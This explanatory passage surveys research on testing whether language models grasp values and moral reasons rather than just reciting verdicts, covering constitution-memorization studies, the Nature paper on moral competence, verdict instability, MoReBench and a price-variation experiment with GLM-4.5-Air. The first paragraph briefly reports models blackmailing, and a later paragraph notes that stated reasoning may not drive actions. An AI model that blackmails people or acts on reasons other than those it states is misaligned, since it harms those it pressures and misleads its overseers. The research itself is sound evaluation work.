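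Kutasov and colleagues looked for this gap in their own models. Models that remembered more facts about the constitution also tended to answer questions about values better and to blackmail less often, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite it. But reinforcement learning later improved the models' memory of the constitution without improving their answers to open questions about values. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

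For similar reasons, researchers who test models' moral judgment have started to look beyond verdicts. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a paper in *Nature*, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations. According to UAB, one author's university, the paper argues that current tests can't prove competence, and that this matters when considering whether to let a model decide how to allocate organ transplants.

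*Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, defines competence more loosely, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. A model that had memorized the right verdicts could arguably meet that definition, but it would fail the one in *Nature*. Both groups criticize existing tests, and Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that these tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments.

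A model's verdicts can also be too unstable to reveal what it values. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* examines dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Very small, morally irrelevant changes to the labels on the options altered the conclusions about what a model preferred.

*MoReBench* (2025) tests models' reasoning directly. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked out of kindness. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy listed at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid, and weighted each by importance. Another expert reviewed the list. A language model then checks the tested model's reasoning against it. This is much like measuring the rationale consistency of a reward model, except that the experts write down what ought to matter instead of why they made a choice.

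To check that the grades didn't depend on the verdict, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in the same 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average. The researchers also found that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it reasoned about these dilemmas.

Even a perfect score on such a test wouldn't show that a model had found a group's actual reasons for its norms. The experts' lists contain justifications, and the group may hold its norms for other reasons. A perfect score also wouldn't show that the model's reasoning has much influence on what it does. For some commercial models, the graders saw only a summary of the reasoning, generated by another system.

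A more direct test, like the fieldworker's, is to change a fact that matters under only one of the reasons. Baines and colleagues varied how much more the charter's crew cost than the cheapest one, a factor the charter never mentions. As the price difference grew, the copy of GLM-4.5-Air that had seen only examples consistent with both aims kept choosing the charter's crew, while the copy with 164 contrary examples chose it less and less. Asking only about the charter would have drawn much the same answers from both copies.
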